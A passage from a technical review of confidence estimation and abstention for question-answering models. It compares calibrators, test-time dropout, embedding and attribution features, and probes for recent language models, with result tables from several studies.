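*Know When To Abstain*, a Stanford course project by Xie and Wang, used the same six datasets and 20 pairs. Their mentor had worked on the 2020 experiments. They trained a calibrator made of boosted decision trees on 2,000 SQuAD questions and 2,000 outside ones. Its 20 inputs included measures of how strongly the question and the passage were linked inside BERT, but not passage length.

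| Coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Kamath and colleagues | Xie and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7 | 51.3 |
| Calibrator, known outside domain only | not reported | 48.7 |
| Calibrator, both | 56.1 | 57.7 |

The overall gain over MaxProb is almost the same in both experiments, at 7.8 and 7.5 points, but outside examples account for about a third of it in the first and six-sevenths in the second. In the second experiment, a calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 1.1 points, and the outside examples added 6.4. The different inputs may explain the difference in shares. The amount of data may also explain it, because Xie and Wang don't say whether the SQuAD-only calibrator had 4,000 examples or only 2,000. The benefit of a mixed calibrator is therefore better established than the share of it that comes from outside examples.

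A calibrator trained only on examples from outside SQuAD did worse than MaxProb. Without SQuAD examples, it can't learn how much more reliable the base model is on SQuAD questions, and that difference matters most when the same threshold applies to both kinds of question.

Varshney and colleagues tested calibrators more broadly in 2022, on 17 datasets for question answering, detecting duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On outside data, the calibrators barely improved on MaxProb or did worse. This does not contradict the earlier results, because those experiments mixed source and outside data in both training and testing, while these calibrators were trained only on source data and the outside tests contained no source questions. The study still shows that a calibrator trained on source data alone does not reliably help with unfamiliar questions. On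 adversarial datasets, which people design to make models fail, calibrators did worse than MaxProb on all the tasks tested.

### Test-time dropout as an alternative

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. It can also serve as a measure of confidence. If the developer leaves it on after training and runs the same question $K$ times, each run uses a different random selection, or mask, and gives a somewhat different probability $\hat p_i(\hat y)$ to the answer $\hat y$. Two scores follow:

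$$c_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat p_i(\hat y),\qquad c_{\text{var}}=-\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\hat p_1(\hat y),\dots,\hat p_K(\hat y)\bigr].$$

The first is the average probability. The second treats an answer as more certain the less its probability varies. Kamath and colleagues used 30 masks. They also trained calibrators that used the averaged probabilities instead of the ordinary ones, with the variance as an extra input.

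| Method | Outside examples | AURC (×100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Coverage at 90% accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | no | 28.13 | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Dropout mean | no | 18.35 | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Dropout mean, retrained base model | yes | 17.72 | 59.6 | 30.4 |
| Calibrator with dropout inputs, SQuAD only | no | 17.84 | 58.4 | 34.3 |
| Calibrator with dropout inputs, mixed | yes | 17.31 | 60.0 | 35.0 |

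The plain average did slightly better on all three measures than the mixed calibrator without dropout, which had 56.1% coverage at 80% accuracy. The average needs no calibrator, held-out questions or outside examples. However, it requires 30 runs of the base model for every question and access to the network's internals, which a developer using someone else's model through an interface may not have. The ordinary calibrator needs one run and the output probabilities.

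The variance alone did very badly, probably because it ranks some unlikely answers among the most certain. A probability with mean $m$ has a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, so an answer that gets a probability of about 0.05 under every mask has almost no variance and is scored as highly certain.

Dropout also weakens the case for using outside examples to train a calibrator. At 80% accuracy, the retrained base model with the dropout mean comes within 0.4 points of the best calibrator's coverage (59.6% against 60.0%), compared with a gap of 4.3 points without dropout. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator keeps a clear lead, with 35.0% coverage against 30.4%, so a developer with a stricter target has more reason to train one. Dropout also reduces the benefit from mixing, to 1.6 points at 80% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%.

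It is unclear how far the dropout result extends beyond question answering. Varshney and colleagues found that dropout worked best for detecting duplicate questions but did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, especially on outside data.

### Which outside domain to choose

Kamath and colleagues found that the mixed calibrator had a better AURC than MaxProb for all 20 pairs, and that the gain was larger when the known and unseen domains were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both have long passages of web text from search results, helped each other the most. NewsQA, the only other dataset whose passages don't come from Wikipedia, helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs.

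Xie and Wang give the AURC for every pair, so readers can calculate how much of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking was closed by training on each known domain.

| Known outside domain | HotpotQA unseen, % | NewsQA unseen, % | SearchQA unseen, % | TriviaQA unseen, % | Natural Questions unseen, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | – | 13 | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| NewsQA | 25 | – | 20 | 28 | 10 |
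| SearchQA | 23 | 15 | – | 29 | 14 |
| TriviaQA | 25 | 20 | 26 | – | 14 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 10 | 23 | 19 | – |

TriviaQA and SearchQA were again the most useful known domains for each other. TriviaQA was also the best choice for the other three datasets, sometimes narrowly, so similarity to the unseen domain is only part of the explanation. Natural Questions was the least useful known domain for three of the four others. Its short Wikipedia passages are much like SQuAD's, so they may have given the calibrator little new information. A developer who can't predict what users will ask might therefore do better with examples that differ clearly from the source data, although five datasets are too few to establish a rule.

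The two experiments gave different results for HotpotQA. In the second, coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 35.4% with MaxProb to between 43.8% and 49.1%, depending on the known domain, the largest gain among the five datasets. The calibrators had different inputs, so the poor result on HotpotQA in the first experiment may be due more to the limits of that calibrator's inputs than to any special difficulty of questions that combine two paragraphs.

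### When examples from the test domain are available

The calibrator's advantage over retraining depends on the test domain being unseen. When Kamath and colleagues used 2,000 examples from the test domain, retraining the base model and using MaxProb gave a lower (better) AURC than training a calibrator, 16.35 versus 17.87.

| AURC (×100) | No outside examples | Examples from another outside domain | Examples from the test domain |
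|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, retrained base model | 20.54 (not retrained) | 19.61 | 16.35 |
| Calibrator | 19.27 | 18.47 | 17.87 |

Retraining helps mostly in the domain that supplied the examples. The base model's accuracy on SearchQA rose from 18.0% to 59.8% when its training data included 2,000 SearchQA questions, but only to between 20% and 26% when the added examples came from one of the other four outside datasets. Averaged over all 20 pairs of training and test datasets, accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 38.9% to 41.4%, though it fell slightly on HotpotQA and NewsQA.

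A calibrator's gains carry over to unseen domains much better than those from retraining. Training the calibrator on examples from the test domain lowered AURC by 2.67 points compared with MaxProb on the original base model, and using examples from a different outside domain lowered it by 2.07 points, or 78% as much. For retraining, the reductions were 4.19 and 0.93 points, so the outside domain gave 22% as much. Xie and Wang's results also imply about 70% for the calibrator. Part of the calibrator's gain comes from having any calibrator, whatever its training data, but unseen domains get that benefit too.

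Retraining does better in the familiar case because the base model answers more questions correctly, not because MaxProb ranks the answers better. The best possible AURC, calculated from accuracy, averages about 6.2 for the retrained models, compared with 9.64 for the original model. This 3.4-point drop accounts for most of the 4.2-point improvement. The calibrator is still closer to a perfect ranking (8.2 points away) than the retrained model's MaxProb (10.1).

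The two methods serve different purposes, and a developer with enough labelled examples could use some to retrain the base model and the rest to train a calibrator for the new model. Kamath and colleagues didn't report results for that combination, since every calibrator in their comparisons was paired with a base model trained without outside data.

### Similarity in newer language models

Evidence from 2026 supports the importance of similarity between domains, in a different setting. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered medicine, general academic subjects and arithmetic. For each question, they compared the trained confidence with two quantities:

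- accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gave to the correct option;
- output consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly.

Output consistency, like MaxProb, is high whenever the model strongly favours one answer, even a wrong one. A calibrator is only worth training if it can do better than these two measures.

Training helped on unseen topics that were close to the training questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different categories of arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The medical topics in the test set were further from those in the training set, and there confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident about many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option.

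Yax and colleagues then measured how far each test question was from the 100 nearest training questions, using text embeddings, which represent similar texts as nearby points. The further away a question was, the more its confidence score matched consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation across all questions was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. This suggests that training helps in distant domains mainly by improving estimates of how strongly the model favours an answer, and that confident errors there remain hard to catch. But each model learned from one dataset at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding a second would help.

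In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts. They trained one probe on a mixture of TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It often ranked first or second on other datasets of the same two kinds, such as SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MATH (competition problems). On the exam questions of MMLU and GPQA, which belong to neither kind, a mixed probe beat single-dataset probes for some models but not others.

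Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual success rates, so these results reflect the level of confidence as well as the ranking. The level matters when different domains share a threshold. Qwen3-8B answered only 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly. A probe trained on TriviaQA had a Brier score of 0.06 there, but one trained on MATH scored 0.86, so it typically predicted success rates above 90%. In a system that handled both mathematics and factual questions, that probe would let through most of the wrong factual answers.

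Other results also show limited transfer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), training confidence probes on one domain gave no stable improvement on others across factual recall, logic and mathematics, although the probes did transfer between datasets that required similar reasoning. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one way of training confidence predictors lost its advantage over the alternatives when the domain changed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports better transfer from probes trained jointly on several datasets, an approach closer to the 2020 recipe. That recipe was never tested on a change as large as the one from trivia to mathematics, because all six of its datasets require the base model to find a short span in a passage.

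## Which features of the question, passage and answer predict correctness?

In the 2020 experiments, the answer probabilities and the length of the passage contributed most of the predictive power. Later calibrators added measures of agreement between repeated runs, signs that a text is unfamiliar, and the base model's internal vectors. All of these help predict errors to some degree, but what several of them indicate differs between datasets.

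### Answer probabilities and lengths

Kamath and colleagues tested their mixed calibrator with some of its seven features removed.

| Features removed | AURC (×100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Coverage at 90% accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.47 | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Answer length | 18.60 | 55.7 | 29.3 |
| Highest probability | 18.61 | 55.5 | 29.3 |
| Second- to fifth-highest probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
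| Passage length | 19.79 | 51.7 | 24.2 |
| All five probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6 | 0.1 |

Without any probabilities, coverage at 80% accuracy falls by more than half, and at 90% the system can answer almost no questions. The two lengths still give some information about correctness, since a random ordering would have an average AURC of about 40.

The highest probability is useful by itself, with MaxProb giving 48.2% coverage, but it adds little to the other four probabilities because they nearly determine it. If the runners-up have little probability, the top answer usually has most of what remains. The table shows what each feature adds to the others, which can be much less than its value alone.

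Runner-up probabilities help predict correctness because they show whether another answer was nearly as likely under the base model. They can mislead when the runner-up is the same answer with an extra word, such as "under gravity" and "gravity". None of the five helps much when the base model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

According to Kamath and colleagues, passage length matters because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because length differs greatly between domains. A typical NewsQA passage of 599 tokens has 179,700 possible spans, 19 times as many as a typical SQuAD passage. But length does little to predict the base model's low accuracy on Natural Questions, where it gets only 43% of questions right although the passages are almost as short as SQuAD's.

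Removing passage length as a feature lowers coverage by 4.4 points, so outside examples may help partly by giving the calibrator long passages to learn from. But outside examples also improved Xie and Wang's calibrator, which didn't use passage length.

Kamath and colleagues also tried question length and the word overlap between question and passage, but dropped both because they did not improve results on the validation set. They suggest that such features can predict correct answers on one dataset and wrong answers on another. For example, a long SQuAD question may be easier because it has more words to match against the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions with "and", which a model trained on SQuAD handles badly.

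Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, added an answer's rank among the base model's candidates to the calibrator's features. They trained the calibrator on the three best answers to each question, which gave it more correct answers to learn from. The three often have similar probabilities, so the calibrator needs the rank to tell them apart. On questions about medical records, adding rank cut expected calibration error from 9.3% to 1.8% when the training and test records came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, it raised the error slightly, from 11.7% to 12.7%.

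Adding more hand-made features doesn't necessarily help. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier for a system that finds its own passages. The classifier used a longer list of features, including the lengths of the question, passage and answer, the scores of other candidates, and how often the answer appeared in the passage, the question and the other candidates. On Natural Questions, the base model's mean confidence was 0.73 for right answers and 0.62 for wrong ones. The classifier raised these means to 0.95 and 0.85, but the gap between them stayed about the same. The gap didn't widen on HotpotQA either, though the classifier had trained only on Natural Questions. The classifier may still have reordered some answers, because a difference in means is a crude measure of ranking.

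### Agreement between runs

Dropout tests whether an answer keeps its probability when the network changes slightly. An answer that depends on a few fragile connections should lose probability under some dropout masks. In the 2020 experiments, the average over 30 runs was a good confidence score, but the variance was a very poor one. Jagannatha and Yu gave their calibrator the 10th and 90th percentiles of ten runs as well as the mean. Calibration error on the unfamiliar medical records fell from 13.3% to 12.4%, a change no larger than the variation between repeated trainings, and it barely changed on SQuAD.

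Si and colleagues found that agreement between copies of the model saved during training was a stronger signal of correctness. They saved five copies of the base model as it trained and gave the final answer a confidence of 1 if enough of them agreed with it, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the question was who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in the film *Pulp Fiction*. Earlier copies gave the right answer, Urge Overkill, but the final model switched to Neil Diamond, the original singer. The final model's confidence in that answer was 0.93, but the agreement score was 0.

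On Natural Questions, right answers had a mean agreement score of 0.74 and wrong ones 0.37, a much wider gap than before. On HotpotQA the means were 0.66 and 0.44. Forcing scores to 0 or 1 widens the gap somewhat by itself, but doing this to the base model's confidence on Natural Questions gave means of 0.47 and 0.30, a smaller gap. The method requires copies of the model saved during training, which developers using someone else's model won't usually have.

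With current language models, developers can instead sample several answers and check whether they agree. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compared such methods with detectors that use the internal signals of Qwen3.5-9B. On TriviaQA questions that the model answered from memory, the best sampling method had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for the paper's own detector. The model got 71% of these questions right, so agreement was usually a good sign. On Natural Questions with a passage supplied, several sampling methods scored only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If a model misreads a passage the same way every time, its answers will agree even though they are wrong.

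### Language-model perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 50 equally likely words. High perplexity suggests unfamiliar text, on which the base model should make more mistakes. But a passage's familiarity doesn't determine how hard its answers are to find.

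Jagannatha and Yu tested perplexity as a feature in a setting that should have suited it. They trained a base model and a calibrator on questions about one collection of medical records, then tested them on another. The questions had the same forms, and only the passages came from a new source. The base model's exact match fell from 71% on the first collection to 32% on the second, so the calibrator had many new errors to detect. A small language model trained on the first collection computed the perplexities.

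Adding perplexity barely changed calibration error on the new records, from 12.7% to 12.6%. In a version without the rank feature, it raised the error from 11.7% to 12.4%. One likely reason is that the calibrator was trained only on records like those the language model knew, so its training data included few high-perplexity passages. Perplexity might be more useful in a calibrator trained on several domains. When the researchers used the calibrator's score to choose among each question's candidate answers, exact match on the new records was 32.0% with or without perplexity. They didn't report how well the scores ranked answers to different questions, which matters more for abstention.

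A perplexity score based on a language model's output probabilities did no better in Liu and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC was 0.50 for questions answered from memory, on data of the same kind as their training set.

### Similarity between the words of an answer

Inside a transformer, the type of network that BERT uses, each layer computes a vector, or hidden state, for every token. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, noticed that when a base model found the right span, the vectors of the answer's tokens tended to cluster together, away from the rest of the passage. When it was wrong, the answer's tokens were mixed in with the others. A tight cluster may mean that the network has picked out those words as a unit. They measured this with the average cosine similarity between the $T$ vectors of the answer, after removing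 minor directions of variation:

$$s=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<k}\frac{h_j\cdot h_k}{\|h_j\|\,\|h_k\|}.$$

The base model was DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT. In the last two layers, similarity was higher for right answers by about 0.09 on SQuAD and 0.13 on SubjQA, a set of questions about reviews of products, books, hotels and the like. For one correct answer about a hotel, "great bathroom", similarity was 0.29 in the third layer and 0.62 in the fourth. For a wrong SQuAD answer, "atheistic", similarity stayed at about 0.3 or below in every layer.

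They then trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the mean and spread of the similarities at each layer. The comparison features were simple, including answer length, word overlap between answer and question, and the similarity of their average hidden states. The scores below are macro F1, which gives equal weight to detecting right and wrong answers.

| Features | SQuAD | SubjQA |
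|---|---|---|
| None (always predicts the commoner class) | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Simple features | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Similarities within the answer | 49.2 | 69.4 |
| Both | 87.9 | 74.6 |

The simple features worked well on SQuAD and much less well on the reviews in SubjQA, while the similarities did the opposite. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of feature would work on a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. The paper also reports a much higher SubjQA score, 90.5, but the features behind it were calculated with knowledge of whether the answer was right, so a deployed system couldn't use them.

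The method also fails for single-token answers, because there is no pair of vectors to compare. The paper calls the method unsupervised, but the classifier learned from answers labelled right or wrong, as other calibrators do.

### Embeddings of the whole input

Apart from passage length, the seven original features contain nothing about the input itself. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave the calibrator a summary of the question and passage. They took the vector $h_i$ that the base model's final layer computes for each of the $n$ tokens in the input and averaged them:

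$$\phi(q,c)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ the passage. For BERT-base this gives 768 numbers. They suggest that a calibrator can use these to recognise questions about rare people or places, or questions that share few words with the passage. But embeddings from different datasets are also easy to tell apart, so the calibrator may learn which dataset a question resembles. Averaging can also bury the answer, which may be two words out of several hundred.

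The researchers used back-translation to give the calibrator a second embedding. One translation model turned the question or the passage into French or German, and another turned it back into English, usually with slightly different wording. For example, "When did Edward return?" became "When did Edward come back?" The base model then processed the reworded input, and the calibrator received both the original and the new embedding. The researchers checked 100 reworded questions and found that 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it and 17 were hard to judge. One question asked for a formula in "big O notation", but its reworded version left out the notation. Rewording the question and passage together did not improve results further, perhaps because it added too much noise.

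The base model was trained on SQuAD. The calibrator used XGBoost, a software library for boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One version of the calibrator was trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and another on SQuAD and HotpotQA. The "earlier features" below are 17 numbers based on the 2020 calibrator, including dropout means and variances for the five highest probabilities. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy on new questions from the calibrator's two training datasets ("same") and from the remaining four datasets ("other").

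| Calibrator's inputs | With Natural Questions: same / other, % | With HotpotQA: same / other, % |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 49.2 / 45.9 | 38.4 / 38.3 |
| Earlier features | 53.4 / 51.5 | 40.9 / 39.7 |
| Embedding | 57.8 / 54.3 | 43.1 / 41.6 |
| Embedding and earlier features | 59.1 / 56.5 | 43.3 / 42.7 |
| The same, plus reworded passage | 60.7 / 57.6 | 44.3 / 43.9 |
| The same, plus reworded question instead | 59.3 / 55.9 | 42.4 / 42.5 |

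The embedding beats the earlier features in all four tests, and combining them works better than using either alone. With training on Natural Questions, coverage on other datasets is 11.7 points higher than with MaxProb. The earlier features account for 5.6 points of that gain, adding the embedding contributes 5.0, and adding the reworded passage contributes 1.1. With training on HotpotQA, the total gain is only 5.6 points, so the choice of training data matters at least as much as the extra features.

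Rewording the passage helped in every test, whereas rewording the question had mixed effects on coverage but improved AUROC in the version with Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues think this is because real search queries are more ambiguous than questions crowdworkers write with a passage in view.

The coverage figures on other datasets are hard to reconcile with the description of the test. The SQuAD model in the 2020 experiments answered an average of 38% of questions correctly on the four datasets other than SQuAD and Natural Questions. Even with a perfect ranking, a model with that accuracy could answer only about 47% of questions at 80% accuracy, well short of 57.6%. The test may have included SQuAD questions, or the base model may have been more accurate. For the embedding alone, an appendix also gives coverage exactly five points higher than the main results in both tests of the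 version with Natural Questions. The order of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages because AUROC supports it. On other datasets, AUROC rises from 66.7 with MaxProb to 69.2 with the earlier features and 72.1 with the best combination.

Attribution features, which measure how much each input word influenced the answer, are another way to give the calibrator information about the text.

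### Adversarial passages

Adversarial SQuAD ends a passage with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't change the correct answer. A base model that relies on matching words may choose its answer from the added sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained one calibrator on these examples and another on 1,000 questions from each of the six ordinary datasets, then tested both on adversarial passages.

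| Calibrator's training data | Earlier features: coverage at 80% accuracy, % | With embeddings and reworded passage, % |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 ordinary questions | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| About 800 adversarial questions | 25.4 | 37.3 |

Adversarial training barely improved results with the earlier features, probably because the base model's probabilities are similar whether or not the added sentence has misled it. The embeddings contained useful information, but the calibrator could use it only after training on examples of the attack. The best AUROC was 55.1 after training on six ordinary datasets, only slightly above the 50 expected by chance, and 65.2 after training on 800 adversarial questions.

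This limits how far the results on other datasets generalize. A richer set of features may help in domains that differ in subject or style but still fail on a new kind of error. The 37.3% figure may not carry over to other attacks either, since the calibrator was trained and tested on the same one.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried an embedding from an ordinary BERT model separate from the base model. The calibrator used the vector for a special token at the start of the input, which can serve as a summary of the question and passage. It needed only one thing from the base model, a record of which training questions that model had answered correctly.

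They measured how often each calibrator correctly classified an answer as right or wrong on the four other datasets.

| Calibrator's inputs | Trained with HotpotQA, % | Trained with Natural Questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| Earlier features | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Generic BERT embedding | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Base model's embedding | 63.7 | 64.3 |

The generic embedding beat MaxProb both times, and with HotpotQA it also beat the earlier features. A developer without access to a model's probabilities or internals could therefore still build a calibrator, and could even decide to abstain before running the base model. However, such a calibrator uses only the question and passage to predict how hard a question is for the base model, so its score would stay the same if the model changed its answer from wrong to right.

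In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and varied the information it received. Some versions received only the question. Adding the chosen option raised accuracy by 4 points for calibrators trained on one model's answers, and by 7 points for one trained on the answers of eight models. Adding the full response raised accuracy further. From the question alone, a calibrator can learn which subjects a model often gets wrong. With the option, it can also use its own knowledge of the subject, and with the full response it can detect signs of doubt such as "I believe the answer is 4".

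Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for logic problems. In an ordinary test, a probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline that used output probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as its length, had 0.681. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe picked the right one 74% of the time and the baseline 52%. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond difficulty, though it may have been a side effect of timing, since the correct response stated its final answer later in 78% of a second set of pairs.

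Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the answer is the most informative part of the detector's input. When they removed the answer's tokens and retrained the detector, AUROC fell by about 0.02 with a passage and 0.01 without one. Removing the question or the passage lowered AUROC by at most 0.006. The vectors for the answer's tokens already reflect the text before them, so a detector can pick up some effects of the passage without the passage's own tokens.

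Hidden states were the strongest single kind of feature for Qwen3.5-9B, but their advantage was mainly on unfamiliar data. Without a passage, hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.834 on the kinds of questions used in training, compared with 0.832 for a combination of probabilities, attention and other internal signals. On Natural Questions, which the detector had not trained on, hidden states had an AUROC of 0.795 and the other signals had 0.754. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.814.

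The value of the other signals depended on whether the model had a passage. When the model answered from memory, token probabilities improved about three-quarters of the decisions they changed, while attention improved only about half. With a passage, attention improved 81% of the decisions it changed, and token probabilities were less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the attention features responded to whether the passage contained the answer word for word, so the reliability of these features depends on how good the retrieved passage is.

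## Do explanations of the model's behaviour make better features?

Explanations help a calibrator a great deal on passages designed to mislead the base model, but only slightly on ordinary questions from a new domain. An explanation here assigns an attribution to each word of the input. In 2021, Ye and Durrett turned these attributions into calibrator features, reasoning that a model that ignores the names in a question is more likely to get it wrong. Their method needs only the base model's inputs and output probabilities, so it also works when a developer can reach the model only through an interface.

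### From masked words to features

For each question, the method goes through five steps.

1. Run the base model on the question and passage, and note its answer.
2. Replace a random selection of tokens with a mask symbol and record the new probability of that same answer. Ye and Durrett did this 2,048 times per question.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which tokens were present. Its weight for each token is that token's attribution.
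4. Label each token with its segment (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech.
5. Add up the attributions of all tokens that share a label, which gives features such as "attribution to proper nouns in the question".

For step 3, let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and let $h_x(z)$ be the masked version of input $x$. The linear model is $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and its weights minimise

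$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(h_x(z))-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the base model's probability for the original answer, $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights, and $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much each masked version counts.

LIME and SHAP, the two explanation methods that Ye and Durrett used, differ in $\pi_x$. LIME gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original input. SHAP gives a version with $k$ of $n$ tokens present the weight

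$$\pi_x(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)},$$

which is largest when nearly all or nearly none of the tokens remain. With ten tokens, a version that keeps only one counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. This choice makes $\phi_i$ an estimate of the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. For text, it is the average change in the answer's probability when token $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added.

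An example with invented numbers shows what the features can detect. Given the passage "Lena Ortiz founded Acme. Tom Reed founded Apex." and the question "Who founded Acme?", the base model correctly answers "Lena Ortiz". Given the passage "Ana Silva designed Orion. Paul Webb designed Vega." and the question "Who designed Orion?", it wrongly answers "Paul Webb". It assigns each answer a probability of 0.90.

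| Label | Tokens | Acme (right) | Orion (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-word in question | Who | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Verb in question | founded / designed | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Proper noun in question | Acme / Orion | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Whole question | all three | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Proper nouns in passage | the four names outside the answer | 0.16 | −0.02 |

According to the linear model, masking "Acme" in the question would lower the first answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.52, while masking "Orion" would lower the second's only to 0.87. The base model apparently found "Paul Webb" by matching the verb. MaxProb, the lengths of the passage and answer, and the number of words of each type are identical in the two cases, so a calibrator can't use them to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Total attribution to the question is also nearly the same, so it matters that the attribution is split by part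 of speech.

Three segments and 25 part-of-speech tags make $3+3\times25=78$ labels. Ye and Durrett gave a random forest 163 inputs: the seven earlier features, plus the token count and total attribution for each label. They also trained a version without the attributions, which shows how much the labels contribute by themselves.

### Calibrating with labels from the new domain

The base model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same design but more training. After training on SQuAD, its exact match was 85.5% on SQuAD, 62.1% on adversarial SQuAD, 53.2% on TriviaQA and 50.7% on HotpotQA. For each of the other three datasets, Ye and Durrett trained a calibrator on 500 labelled examples, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The calibrator was therefore trained on examples from the test domain, unlike in the 2020 experiments.

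The scores below are areas under the curve of F1 against coverage, where higher is better. A random ranking would score the base model's average F1, $a$. No ranking can score more than $a-a\ln a$, which a perfect ranking reaches when every answer is either fully right or fully wrong.

| Calibrator's inputs | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
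| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven earlier features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus label counts | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions instead | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Upper limit | 94.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 |

On adversarial SQuAD, MaxProb is barely better than a random ordering, and the calibrator with LIME closes more than half of the gap between MaxProb and the upper limit. On the other two datasets, it closes only about 14%. When the system answered only its most confident quarter of adversarial questions, average F1 was 92.3 with LIME, 82.9 with label counts and 72.4 with MaxProb. RoBERTa averaged 92.2 on all ordinary SQuAD questions, so the attack mostly failed on the questions selected using LIME.

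Attributions alone account for 6.4 points on adversarial SQuAD, 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA. The standard deviations across splits were 1.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so even the smaller gains are consistent. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all three datasets. Ye and Durrett suggest that SHAP puts too much weight on inputs with almost every word masked, which may not be meaningful questions.

On adversarial SQuAD, the random forest's most important features were the attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage. The misleading sentence usually contains the wrong names, so a model that relied on the names in the question was more likely to be right. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the base model's probabilities were the most important features, and attributions to proper nouns and wh-words in the question ranked lower.

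The extra inputs did not require much more data. With only 100 labelled examples, the calibrator with LIME beat MaxProb by 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on HotpotQA. The calibrator using just the seven earlier features did worse than MaxProb on both.

Retraining the base model is a strong alternative for developers who can change it. Ye and Durrett retrained RoBERTa on the same 500 examples and used its MaxProb, which scored 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the LIME calibrator. On TriviaQA the calibrator scored higher, 78.7 to 77.6. The first two results fit the 2020 finding that retraining is the better use of examples from the test domain.

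### Calibrating for a domain without labels

Ye and Durrett also tested two ways of using a calibrator on an unseen domain. In the first, they trained it on 500 examples from one outside dataset and tested it on another, with no ordinary SQuAD questions in either set. In the second, they followed the 2020 design and trained it on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from a known outside domain. Scores in the second test are higher mainly because half of its test questions come from SQuAD, so those scores should only be compared with each other.

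| Known → unseen domain | Outside questions only: MaxProb / seven features / LIME | Mixed with SQuAD: MaxProb / seven features / LIME |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → HotpotQA | 75.7 / 76.7 / 77.0 | 87.6 / 88.7 / 92.1 |
| HotpotQA → TriviaQA | 76.7 / 77.0 / 77.9 | 88.7 / 91.4 / 92.3 |
| TriviaQA → adversarial | 70.9 / 70.5 / 69.3 | 85.0 / 85.6 / 90.9 |
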